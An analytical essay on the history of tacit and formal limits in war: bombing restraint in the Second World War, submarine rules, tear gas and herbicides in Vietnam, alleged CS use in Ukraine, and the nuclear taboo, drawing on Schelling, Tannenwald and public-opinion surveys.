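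The crew then had to find the factory. At night they worked out their position mainly from compass heading, speed, time and a forecast of the wind. If the forecast was wrong by ten miles an hour and they did not correct for it, they would be thirty miles off course after three hours. Cloud and blackout hid landmarks, and anti-aircraft fire made it dangerous to circle and look for them. Even in daylight, a British bomber sent against German warships on 4 September 1939 hit Esbjerg, in neutral Denmark, about a hundred miles from its target.

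The best figures on bombing accuracy come from the Butt Report of August 1941. David Bensusan-Butt, a British civil servant, examined more than 600 photographs taken by night bombers during attacks in June and July. Among the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The figure was two in three over the French ports, one in ten over the hazy industrial Ruhr, and one in fifteen on moonless nights. A circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 80 square miles, enough to contain a fair-sized city. An order to hit only a factory therefore gave its neighbours very little protection, and those being bombed could not tell from the damage what the order had been.

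### The collapse of restraint, 1939–42

On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the belligerents to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany was already bombing Poland, and it went on to bomb Warsaw deliberately. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the main reason was that Poland, like Ethiopia when it was attacked with gas, had little means of hitting back.

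Britain and Germany did show restraint toward each other. Hitler ordered that Germany should not be the one to start an air war, and British bombers attacked ships but not targets on land. In practice the two sides mostly avoided bombing each other's soil, a simpler limit than any in the 1923 rules. This limit survived a breach in March 1940, when German aircraft attacking the fleet at Scapa Flow killed a civilian on Orkney and Britain replied by bombing a seaplane base on the German island of Sylt. Both sides then went back to attacking ships. This counts against the prediction that even a small, open breach will be hard to contain, although neither side yet had much to gain from going further.

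Britain gave up that line deliberately. Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and the following night British bombers attacked roads and railways at Mönchengladbach, in western Germany. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while its defenders were negotiating a surrender. About a thousand people died, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Historians dispute whether the planned attack was meant to help German troops stalled in the city or to frighten the Dutch into surrendering. They also dispute why signals calling off the raid reached only some of the aircraft.

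The next day the British cabinet authorised raids on oil and rail targets east of the Rhine. Scharre and Lamberth present this as a response to Rotterdam. The historian Richard Overy, in *The Bombing War* (2013), attributes it more to the desperate state of the battle in France, and the earlier raid on Mönchengladbach supports his view.

For the rest of that summer both governments said they were attacking only military targets, and they largely meant it. Hermann Göring told his crews to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths, and Hitler reserved the decision on "terror attacks" for himself. But British crews aiming at railways and refineries were already hitting the towns around them. It was also not always clear who had dropped a bomb. On 10 May German crews looking for a French airfield had bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, killing 57 people, and their government blamed the Allies.

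On the night of 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way and bombed central London. Most historians accept that this was an accident. Britain responded the next night by sending bombers to Berlin with orders to hit industrial targets, but thick cloud hid the city and most of the bombs missed. More British raids followed. On 4 September Hitler threatened to eradicate British cities, and three days later the mass bombing of London began.

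Scharre and Lamberth describe an escalation that neither side chose, in which each believed it was only retaliating. This fits the last week of August well, but it leaves out that Churchill chose to answer a stray raid by attacking Berlin, and that Hitler chose to respond on a far larger scale. Historians also disagree about how much Hitler's anger mattered, since German planners already saw an attack on London as a step towards invasion.

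Britain took the final step deliberately. Once the Butt Report had shown that crews could not find factories, Britain could have stopped bombing at night, waited for better navigation, or chosen targets large enough to hit. A directive of 14 February 1942 made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, Bomber Command's main target. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, clarified the next day that crews were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or factories. Some historians attribute this mainly to poor accuracy. Others stress an older belief in the air force, whose former chief Hugh Trenchard had claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property. Britain also had no army fighting in western Europe, so bombing was one of the few ways it could strike Germany.

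### Submarines and the duty to warn

At sea the rule was easier to understand. A warship could sink an enemy warship on sight, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only after bringing the crew to safety. A submarine had to surface to do this, so it lost the advantage of being hidden. Even a merchant ship could then ram it or sink it with a single gun, and the submarine had no room for rescued sailors.

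German submarines mostly kept the rule in the first months of the First World War, but Britain was arming its merchant ships. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the British government assured the United States that these ships would never fire first, while telling their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany answered the British blockade by declaring the waters around Britain a war zone. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than a thousand people, 128 of them American. American protests led Germany to restrain its submarines for months at a time, until it risked unrestricted submarine warfare in early 1917. Germany had returned to the limit more than once after openly breaching it because the United States, a powerful neutral, might otherwise enter the war, as it eventually did.

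Treaties of 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rule but did not make it any safer for submarines to obey. Hitler ordered his submarines to follow it on 3 September 1939. That same evening one of them sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, which its commander had apparently mistaken for an armed ship. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that sailed unlit near Britain or used their radios when stopped. The reason for the second exception was that a ship reporting a submarine's position was acting as a scout for the British navy. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, without going through these stages.

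### Would a total ban have done better?

Scharre and Lamberth guess that total bans might have worked. The best evidence for this is that Britain and Germany both had gas and could drop it on cities, yet withheld it while burning each other's cities with other bombs. Both could retaliate in kind with either weapon, so fear of reprisal alone does not explain why they withheld only gas. Scharre and Lamberth add that leaders could keep gas locked in central depots, while bomber crews flew night after night and could make mistakes, such as bombing the wrong city, that would be impossible if their country had no bombers.

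But aircraft were far more useful to armed forces than gas. The German army relied on them to support its tanks, and Britain had built its strategy around long-range bombing. Scharre and Lamberth answer that bombing cities achieved little. That may be true, but a ban on military aircraft would also have deprived armies of reconnaissance and air support, and states decide whether to sign a ban based on what they expect the weapon to do.

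Royse gives the bluntest version of this reply, that no state in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The words "to its own disadvantage" make the claim hard to refute, since a ban that binds every rival equally may leave nobody at a disadvantage. Still, the record on aircraft is discouraging. States banned all bombing from the air in 1899, but most of the great powers refused to renew the ban once aircraft had become useful. At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932–34, delegates discussed abolishing bombers but could not agree on how to stop countries from converting airliners. Britain also already wanted an exception for "police purposes" in outlying regions, by which it meant bombing rebels in its empire.

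Proposals to ban submarines also followed national interest. Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet to lose, proposed abolishing them in 1921–22, and France was among the states that refused. In an introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy traces the British attitude to 1805, when the inventor Robert Fulton blew up a ship to show Prime Minister William Pitt what underwater attack could do. Lord St Vincent called Pitt a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want".

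The early part of the war allows a rough comparison between a clear limit and a vague one on the same weapon. The limit against bombing each other's soil lasted about eight months and survived several accidents, but Britain dropped it within two days once the battle in France gave it a strong reason to. The vaguer limit, which allowed bombing only military targets, lasted about four months, through much heavier fighting, and navigation errors weakened it from the start. The clearer limit held up better after mistakes, but there is little sign that it was better at stopping a government that had decided to break it. A total ban on bombers would probably have had the same weakness.

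## Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam: how much the word gas covers

The limit on gas outlasted the limits on bombing, but governments had never settled which chemicals it covered. Nobody doubted that it covered chlorine and mustard gas, but tear gas was harder to classify because police used it on their own citizens. Lawyers now class it as a riot control agent, a chemical that irritates the senses and whose effects wear off soon after exposure. In March 1965 reporters learned that American and South Vietnamese forces had been using such agents in the Vietnam War. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, so the treaty did not bind it, though it had long said it would not use poison gas first.

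### How the gas became news

Veith (1999), in *The 'Real' Tailwind*, traces the idea of using tear gas in the war to March 1964, when the American command in Saigon asked to use riot control agents against guerrillas who mixed with villagers. Its superiors in the Pacific warned of hostile propaganda about "gas warfare". In September they suggested that South Vietnam first use CS, a modern tear gas, on rioters at home, so that its government could argue that a weapon it used on its own people could not be immoral to use on an enemy. That November, South Vietnamese paratroopers broke up a Buddhist demonstration with tear gas.

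Tear gas was first used in combat in December 1964, in two attempts to rescue American prisoners. In the second, troops dropped 300 pounds of loose CS and 870 grenades from helicopters. Both raids missed the prison camps, and the gas had little effect. A third operation, early in 1965, targeted a village where commanders expected guerrillas to hide among the inhabitants. Officers drafted a press statement in advance, saying that troops had chosen "a more humane approach" than shelling or bombing and leaving a blank for the number of Viet Cong captured. The gas barely affected the village.

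On 21 March 1965 the photographer Horst Faas went out with South Vietnamese soldiers, some of whom carried gas masks. They used no gas that day, but Faas's report mentioned that they might, and journalists asked about it the next day. The American spokesman gave an answer prepared earlier, which confirmed that troops had used gas before. News stories also quoted an official who called these uses "experiments".

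Japan, India and the communist states objected, as did allies and members of Congress. The British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, publicly urged the Americans to respect world opinion. Washington answered that the agents were ordinary. In remarks published as *Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara on the use of tear gas* (1965), McNamara pointed out that a Pennsylvania company sold all three worldwide. CN, an older tear gas, incapacitated people for about three minutes, and DM, which causes vomiting, for between half an hour and two hours. Time's *The Great Gas Flap* added that Britain had itself used CS in Cyprus and British Guiana.

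Officials were less confident in private. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the affair records a telephone call on 24 March between Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Carl Rowan, who ran the government's information agency. Rowan wanted a promise not to use gas militarily, because the government was "absolutely unsuccessful in selling something that goes under the name of gas". Rusk would not rule out future use. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained to William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, that to the uninformed "all gas is poisonous".

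Rowan and Wheeler were describing something close to Schelling's focal point. Much of the public saw all gas as one category, and explanations about dose and duration did little to change that. This is evidence about foreign and American opinion, but it does not show that the Viet Cong, who had no poison gas to hold back, understood the limit in the same way.

### From rescue to bombardment

Westmoreland restricted tear gas after the outcry. In September 1965 a Marine battalion commander used it without permission to clear guerrillas from caves that also sheltered many civilians. This episode supported the case for tear gas much better than the failed raids had. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, McGeorge Bundy then asked President Johnson to authorise CS and CN, but not DM. Westmoreland would explain that he could use tear gas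 where it was "more humane", especially where civilians were present. Bundy added that even the *New York Times* supported the idea.

Johnson's administration had thus replaced "no gas" with limits on which gases could be used and for what purpose. The limit on purpose did not last long. In February 1966, in Binh Dinh province, helicopters dropped hundreds of tear gas grenades on an area thought to contain enemy troops before B-52 bombers attacked it. A military spokesman said the gas was meant to drive the troops to the surface, where bomb fragments could hit them. American forces went on to blow CS into tunnels, fire it from artillery and scatter it as a powder that kept people out of an area for weeks.

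Purchases of CS for South-East Asia rose from about 250,000 pounds in fiscal year 1965 to about 6 million in 1969. The total from 1964 to 1969 was nearly 14 million pounds, or more than 6,000 tonnes. Purchases are only a rough guide to how much the troops used.

Some of this gas probably saved lives. It helped troops rescue downed aircrews, and people it drove out of tunnels could surrender. Nobody kept figures that could be used to compare how many people it spared with how many it exposed to gunfire. But officers often could not tell whether civilians were inside a bunker, and once they had permission to use gas when civilians might be there, they had little reason not to use it on bunkers that probably held only soldiers.

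### The herbicides

The herbicide programme was older and had attracted less attention. In Operation Ranch Hand, from 1962 to 1971, American aircraft sprayed South Vietnam to strip the forest cover that hid guerrillas and, on a smaller scale, to destroy crops that might feed them. They sprayed about 19 million US gallons (72 million litres) over roughly 3.6 million acres, nearly a tenth of the country. When Rusk discussed the programme in March 1965, officials made the same argument as they had for tear gas. *Rusk Discloses U.S. Use of Weed Killers in Vietnam* (1965), a Realtime1960s repost of news from that month, reports that they described the herbicides as ordinary compounds used in many American gardens.

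The comparison with gardens was misleading, because everyday use at home showed little about the effects of spraying the same chemicals on this scale. More than half of the total was Agent Orange. One of its ingredients, 2,4,5-T, was contaminated with dioxin, which is highly toxic and long-lasting. The military suspended the use of Agent Orange in 1970, after tests found that 2,4,5-T caused birth defects in laboratory animals.

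Herbicides were also harder to fit under the word "gas", since they were liquids aimed at plants. The Protocol covered "analogous" liquids and materials as well, but it was not obvious that a weed killer was analogous to a poison gas. An American government review, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), put lethal chemicals, riot control agents and herbicides into separate categories.

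### "Other" and "similaires"

The Protocol's English and French texts are equally authentic, but they differ. The English text forbids "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which appears to cover every gas used as a weapon. The French text has "asphyxiants, toxiques ou similaires" (asphyxiating, toxic or similar), so someone who thinks that tear gas differs in kind from chlorine can argue that the ban leaves it out. The drafters took the phrase from the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, which has the same mismatch, so the delegates of 1925 probably did not choose it to settle the status of tear gas.

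In 1930, during preparatory talks for the Geneva disarmament conference, Britain said that it read the Protocol as forbidding tear gas and asked whether others agreed. France did, despite the wording of the Protocol's French text, and said the ban covered any gas used for its toxic effect on the body, even if it caused only temporary irritation. Several other governments took the same view, and no party to the Protocol objected. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, did object, but the United States was not then a party. He said that governments used tear gas on their own people in peacetime because it was more humane than the alternatives, and he doubted that they would give it up in war. His objection is better evidence of American policy than of what the parties had accepted, but it shows that the United States was making this argument decades before it used tear gas in Vietnam.

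The 1930 exchange makes the broad reading the stronger one for the states that took part. But a later statement by some parties cannot by itself add to the obligations of the others, and a state that joined afterwards could argue that it had accepted only the treaty's text.

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared in resolution 2603 A that the Protocol embodied a general rule against using any chemical agent of warfare in international armed conflicts for its direct toxic effects on "man, animals or plants". This covered both tear gas and herbicides. The voting record for *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969) shows 80 votes in favour, 3 against and 36 abstentions. The votes against came from the United States and Australia, which were fighting in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting rebels in its African colonies. The resolution was not binding,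 and Britain, Canada and Belgium were among those abstaining, so it is weak evidence that states agreed on what the law already was.

Britain changed its position less than two months later. By then its police had used CS in Northern Ireland. In February 1970 Stewart, the foreign secretary who had criticised the Americans in 1965, told Parliament that the view of 1930 still stood but did not apply to CS because, unlike the tear gases of 1930, it was not significantly harmful except in very unusual circumstances. Two American chemists had already made CS in 1928, though Britain developed it for riot control only in the 1950s. The exception may have been medically reasonable, but it turned a rule about all gases into one that depended on a government's judgement of how harmful each gas was.

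### One gas or many

Supporters of a total ban argued that it was the only limit soldiers could recognise. Troops under a cloud of gas do not know what is in it, and they may assume the worst. If armies may use mild agents, someone has to decide which agents are mild, at what concentration, and how to treat new ones. Bundy's memorandum had already distinguished CS from DM, but troops under attack could not have been expected to tell them apart. In 1921, the US Navy's General Board thought that temporary irritants were not objectionable in themselves, but it advised banning all gas because it would be so hard to separate them from the rest.

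They also feared that mild agents would lead to worse ones, because an army that uses CS acquires masks, shells and experience that would help it to use lethal gas. The French and Germans had tried irritants before the Germans released chlorine in 1915, and Iraq reportedly used tear gas against Iranian troops in 1982, a year or so before it turned to mustard gas. Both cases are consistent with the fear, but the German and Iraqi armies were looking for a way to break or stop an attack and might have turned to poison gas anyway. In Vietnam, however, the United States used thousands of tonnes of CS without moving on to lethal gas, and in November 1969, when CS use was near its peak, President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals.

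The opposing case starts with the Marine outside the cave. Without tear gas, he could lawfully have used grenades, explosives or a flamethrower, any of which would have killed many of the people inside. A ban that removes his least harmful option is hard to defend to the families in the cave. CS seldom kills in the open air, so it causes little of the suffering that led people to condemn gas after the First World War. And if governments think it safe enough to use on crowds that include children and the elderly, it seems odd to say that enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to shoot, need protection from it.

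This argument is convincing when gas replaces more violent weapons, but it fails when gas is used to prepare for an attack with them, as it was before the B-52 raid. Police who fill a building with tear gas normally arrest the people who come out, whereas soldiers may shoot them. The gas looks the same either way, so an enemy cannot tell from it whether the other side is trying to spare lives or kill more efficiently.

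Both sides could therefore be partly right. A rule allowing tear gas only for rescues would save some people if armies kept to it. The American experience suggests they would not for long, but it is only one case, and the United States faced no threat of gas retaliation, which might have deterred it from breaking such a rule.

### From the substance to the purpose

Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in 1970, along with the American view that it did not cover riot control agents or herbicides. The Senate's foreign relations committee refused to proceed on that basis. President Ford resolved the dispute in late 1974 by keeping the legal view but giving up most of the disputed uses as a matter of policy. The Senate then approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States ratified it in 1975.

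Ford set out the policy in Executive Order 11850, of April 1975. It renounces the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and immediately around American bases. It also renounces the first use of riot control agents, except "in defensive military modes to save lives". The examples it gives are

- controlling riots, including riots by prisoners of war, in areas under American control;
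- attacks in which the enemy uses civilians as a screen;
- rescuing downed aircrews and escaping prisoners in remote areas;
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances and armed groups.

The president must approve any such use in war in advance. This requirement may matter as much as the list, because it takes the decision away from officers in the field.

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", but they may use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". A police officer may therefore throw the same CS grenade that a soldier may not throw into an enemy trench. This ended the argument over whether tear gas resembles poison gas, because the answer no longer affects whether soldiers may use it in battle. The convention mentions herbicides only in its preamble, which recognises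 that other agreements and principles already prohibit their use as a method of warfare.

The negotiators did not define "method of warfare". In 1994 the Clinton administration told the Senate that other countries understood the phrase to rule out using tear gas to rescue aircrews or to separate fighters from civilians. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the president to leave Executive Order 11850 unchanged. American policy therefore still lists some permitted uses that many other parties to the Convention consider illegal.

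Violations of a rule based on purpose are usually harder to recognize than violations of a rule based on a substance, but here the setting often reveals the purpose. If a drone drops CS on an occupied trench, nobody is likely to mistake it for policing. For ordinary combat, the Convention comes closer to "no gas" than American practice in Vietnam did. The uncertain cases involve soldiers doing something like police work, for example during an occupation or a prison riot. Another drawback is that governments may lawfully stock CS. They have to declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much, so crates of CS grenades found during an inspection are not in themselves a violation.

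### CS in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine, between two parties to the Convention, has put this line under heavy strain. The Trench's *Chloropicrin and its alleged use in the Ukrainian war (part 3)* reports that by March 2024 Ukraine had counted 1,060 chemical incidents since the invasion of February 2022. By November 2026 Ukraine had counted more than 14,000, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. Both figures come from one side in the war, and better reporting may explain part of the increase.

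The independent evidence is solid but covers much less. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, had two laboratories separately test samples collected by Ukraine. OPCW (2024) reported CS in a grenade from a trench near the village of Illinka, and in the soil beside it, after an incident on 20 September 2024. OPCW (2025) reported it in four more grenades from three incidents that October. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) reported it in another two, found with the remains of a drone that came down near a Ukrainian post on 28 February 2025. In all, the laboratories confirmed CS in seven grenades from five incidents, all near Illinka or the village of Mariivka.

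One witness described a gas attack on the post near Illinka on 12 October 2024, which Russian forces had been shelling since early morning. At about six in the evening, the men in a dugout heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. One went to look, smelled a strong peppery odour and felt his eyes and nose burn. He gave the alarm, and they all put on masks, left by another exit and went along an outside passage to a second dugout. The witness reported no lasting harm, but the gas had made soldiers leave their shelter on a day of heavy shelling. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russian forces drop these munitions to drive soldiers out of shelter, and Reuters has reported similar findings by Western intelligence. American forces used the same tactic in Binh Dinh in 1966.

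The same account supports the argument that soldiers cannot tell gases apart, because the men put on their masks and moved before anyone knew what the substance was. The OPCW published laboratory results for the September incident about two months later.

The OPCW has not said who dropped the grenades. On 17 November 2026 it circulated Ukraine's own investigation of the September incident. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to link the CS to the Russian military. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), the OPCW found that Ukraine's procedures met its standards, and Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect,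 though no court has tried him. The prosecutors allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades.

Russia denies the charge. Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026) reports that its envoy called the video post a fabrication. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using riot control agents and of keeping smoke grenades filled with chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026). Besides the video, the evidence against Russia includes a Russian battalion commander's claim in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, noted in the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. The case against Russia is fairly strong for repeated use of CS, but much less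 certain for the total of 14,000 incidents.

It is harder to judge whether mild agents have led to worse ones. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin as well as riot control agents. That would be a step towards lethal gas, but the public evidence does not establish which was used first, and the OPCW's three reports identified only CS. Neither side has openly used nerve or mustard gas. Ukraine has not announced that it would retaliate with gas, although Schelling's account of a broken limit might suggest that it would. Ukraine depends on governments that support the Convention, so using gas could do it more harm than good.

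Russia denies using tear gas, whereas the United States in 1965 admitted using it and argued that it was not the forbidden kind of gas. If Russia still has to deny a breach, it has not persuaded other governments that the rule has changed, and perhaps has not tried to. The penalties have been modest, however. Krychkovska (2025), in *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, reports that Russia failed for the third year running to win a seat on the Executive Council. Officials from the European Union and 34 countries urged Russia in November 2026 to keep riot control agents off the battlefield. If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, Russian troops had by then been breaking the rule several times a day, on average, for more than four years.

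## Nuclear weapons of very low yield and the line against any nuclear use

The dispute over tear gas was about whether a ban on a weapon also covers its mildest form. Nuclear weapons raise the same question, because engineers can build them with very low yields. In 1961 the US Army began to deploy the Davy Crockett, a weapon that let a small crew fire a 50-pound nuclear warhead from a gun on a jeep. The warhead exploded with the force of 10 or 20 tons of TNT, compared with about 6.5 tons for the Grand Slam, the largest conventional bomb of the Second World War.

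Other nuclear weapons fill much of the range above that. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) lists four settings for the B61-12, an American bomb with an adjustable yield, from 300 to 50,000 tons.

| Weapon | Approximate yield, tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Grand Slam, conventional (1945) | 6.5 |
| MOAB, conventional (2003) | 11 |
| Davy Crockett, nuclear (1961) | 10–20 |
| B61-12, nuclear, lowest setting | 300 |
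| W76-2, nuclear (2019) | 5,000 |
| Hiroshima bomb (1945) | 15,000 |
| B61-12, highest setting | 50,000 |
| W76-1, nuclear (2008) | 90,000 |

"Low yield" is a relative term. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield, so the W76-2 warhead, with a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, would do similar blast damage out to about 70 per cent of the distance (∛⅓ ≈ 0.69).

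Radiation matters as well as explosive force. The Davy Crockett's radiation would probably have killed unprotected people 400 metres away, well beyond the lethal reach of its blast, whereas a conventional bomb emits no radiation. A campaign statement, Columbus Free Press' *Declaration Against US Mini Nuclear Weapons* (2026), points out that even the lowest setting of the B61-12 is about 30 times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb. Governments could fill that gap again, since it exists only because they stopped fielding weapons with yields in between, such as the Davy Crockett, which the army had withdrawn by 1971.

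The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is largely a convention. It is also mostly unwritten, since no treaty binds the nuclear powers to a general ban on using nuclear weapons in war. Yet no country has used them in war since August 1945.

### Schelling's case for zero

In "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling responded to some strategists who argued that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery, so using it would not affect the limits on a war. He replied that they had analysed the weapon's effect on its target but not how enemies settle on limits. He wrote that a Chinese soldier differs no more from a Russian one than a nuclear shell does from an ordinary one, but that it would matter a great deal which of them appeared in a war. He argued that nuclear weapons were different because a powerful tradition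 set them apart.

Schelling then proposed a version of his New York meeting puzzle, in which people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if their answers match. He predicted that those who chose a particular size or range would match few others, if any. Designers could now make nuclear weapons in almost any size, so no one size stood out as a limit. As the weapons became smaller and more versatile, it became harder to find any limit other than zero.

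Schelling drew practical conclusions from the argument, though he did not claim that this exercise proved which limits would last in a war. The first use would probably destroy the limit for later wars as well, so a government that used nuclear weapons to defend a small island should care less about the island than about the precedent. The enemy might reply with nuclear weapons even where they had no military value, to avoid accepting an inferior role.

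He also thought governments could strengthen or weaken the tradition on purpose. A test ban would strengthen it, while using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours might erode it. The record does not support this last claim and may contradict it. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, and governments have carried out some two thousand nuclear tests in all, yet no one has used the weapons in war since 1945. People seem to have drawn the line at using nuclear weapons in war, not at nuclear explosions in general.

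### From ordinary munitions to a class apart

Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), draws on a history by McGeorge Bundy to show how hard President Eisenhower's government tried to remove this line. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that it should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. That October Eisenhower approved a policy of treating atomic weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

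President Johnson took the opposite position in September 1964. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," he said, adding that no nation had used a nuclear weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years". The speech was partly electioneering, since Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who had talked of giving commanders more freedom to use small nuclear weapons. Schelling was struck by the reference to 19 years, because Johnson was treating past restraint as something valuable that had built up over time and that a single use would destroy.

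Eisenhower's statements are useful evidence because they went against the convention. Dulles thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false, yet complained that it constrained him. Schelling concluded that officials cannot abolish such a limit by declaring it gone, because it exists in other people's expectations. He thought this could make a tacit limit harder to destroy than a treaty.

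Both superpowers also spent heavily in case the line against nuclear use held. From 1962 the Kennedy administration pressed its allies to build up conventional forces in Europe. Soviet officials insisted throughout the 1960s that a European war was bound to become nuclear, but they bought aircraft able to deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been of little use in a nuclear war. Schelling called this arms control that neither side acknowledged.

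Schelling did not always advise against using nuclear weapons. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he sent Kennedy a memorandum proposing that, if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use a few to frighten Soviet leaders into bargaining rather than to win a battle. Gavin finds this hard to reconcile with Schelling's writing on stability. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until one side decided it was better to launch an all-out first strike. This is essentially Schelling's own argument about stopping places. Schelling might have answered that a president losing Berlin would have had only bad choices, but his memorandum did not identify a point where the exchange would stop.

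### Taboo, deterrence or prudence

*The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, explains the long restraint in moral terms. After Hiroshima, revulsion grew into a prohibition so strong that officials came to take it for granted. Some believed in it, and others feared how the public and foreign governments would react. In her account of the Korean War, as Goddard and Larkin summarise it, concern about opinion at home and abroad held Eisenhower back, although many of his advisers believed atomic weapons could stop the Chinese. One American official said at the time that an atomic attack might achieve the same military result as a conventional one but would have a vastly different effect on world opinion.

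The rival explanation is that leaders held back out of prudence, because they feared retaliation, doubted that the weapons would help, or worried about setting a precedent. Fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union showed towards each other, and a taboo adds little to that explanation.

Wars against countries without nuclear weapons are a better test. The ban on gas failed the equivalent test, since Italy used gas on Ethiopia and Iraq used it on the Kurds. But the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, where it lost, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands War. Argentina could not have retaliated in kind and had no nuclear-armed ally to retaliate on its behalf. Fear of immediate retaliation therefore cannot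 be the whole explanation.

Limited military usefulness explains some of the remaining restraint. In 1967 four scientists in the Jason group, which advised the Pentagon, studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They estimated that replacing the bombing campaign against North Vietnam would take about 3,000 such weapons a year, because the targets were small and scattered. They also warned that the Soviet Union or China might give the guerrillas similar weapons, and that crowded American bases would be far more vulnerable to them. This warning was about American self-interest, but it rested partly on the precedent that American use would set. In the Falklands, a nuclear attack would have endangered the islanders Britain was trying to rescue.

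Moral reasons, practical reasons and precedent are hard to separate because they usually favor the same decision. Judging from the early cases, though, leaders probably first held back for a mixture of practical and political reasons, and the accumulated restraint then became a reason of its own. Schelling could not recall anyone in 1950 arguing that the United States should avoid using nuclear weapons in Korea in order to build a tradition of non-use.

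The explanations also have different implications for small weapons. Goddard and Larkin distinguish two strands of deterrence. If leaders hold back because nuclear war would be so destructive, less destructive weapons make use more likely. If they hold back because they believe the other side would really retaliate, smaller weapons make use less likely by making that threat more believable. The moral explanation has a similar split, because a taboo on everything nuclear covers a 10-ton warhead as firmly as a 10-megaton one, while an objection to killing civilians applies less firmly to the smaller warhead, at least if it hits a remote military target. By one estimate Goddard and Larkin cite, an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three or four million people with existing missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise, low-yield weapons. They stress that radiation and fire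 could make the real number much higher.

### What the surveys found

One way to look for a taboo against nuclear use is to survey the public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans an invented news story about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. Respondents chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike, each of which would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional strike's chance varied between groups. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional strike's chance was also 90 per cent, and about half did when it was 45 per cent.

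People who hold a taboo in Tannenwald's sense should not abandon it so easily for a better chance of success. However, most people preferred the conventional weapon when it worked equally well, so the nuclear label mattered somewhat. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is much closer to Schelling's reasoning than to moral revulsion.

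Sagan and Valentino tested a harder case in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In a July 2015 survey, a representative sample of Americans read that Iran had attacked a US warship and that Congress had declared war. The president could invade, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers' lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. According to figures from Sagan's talk on the paper, 60 per cent approved of the bomb both when it would kill 100,000 civilians and when it would kill two million. When the alternative to invasion was a conventional bombing raid that would kill 100,000, 67 per cent preferred the raid.

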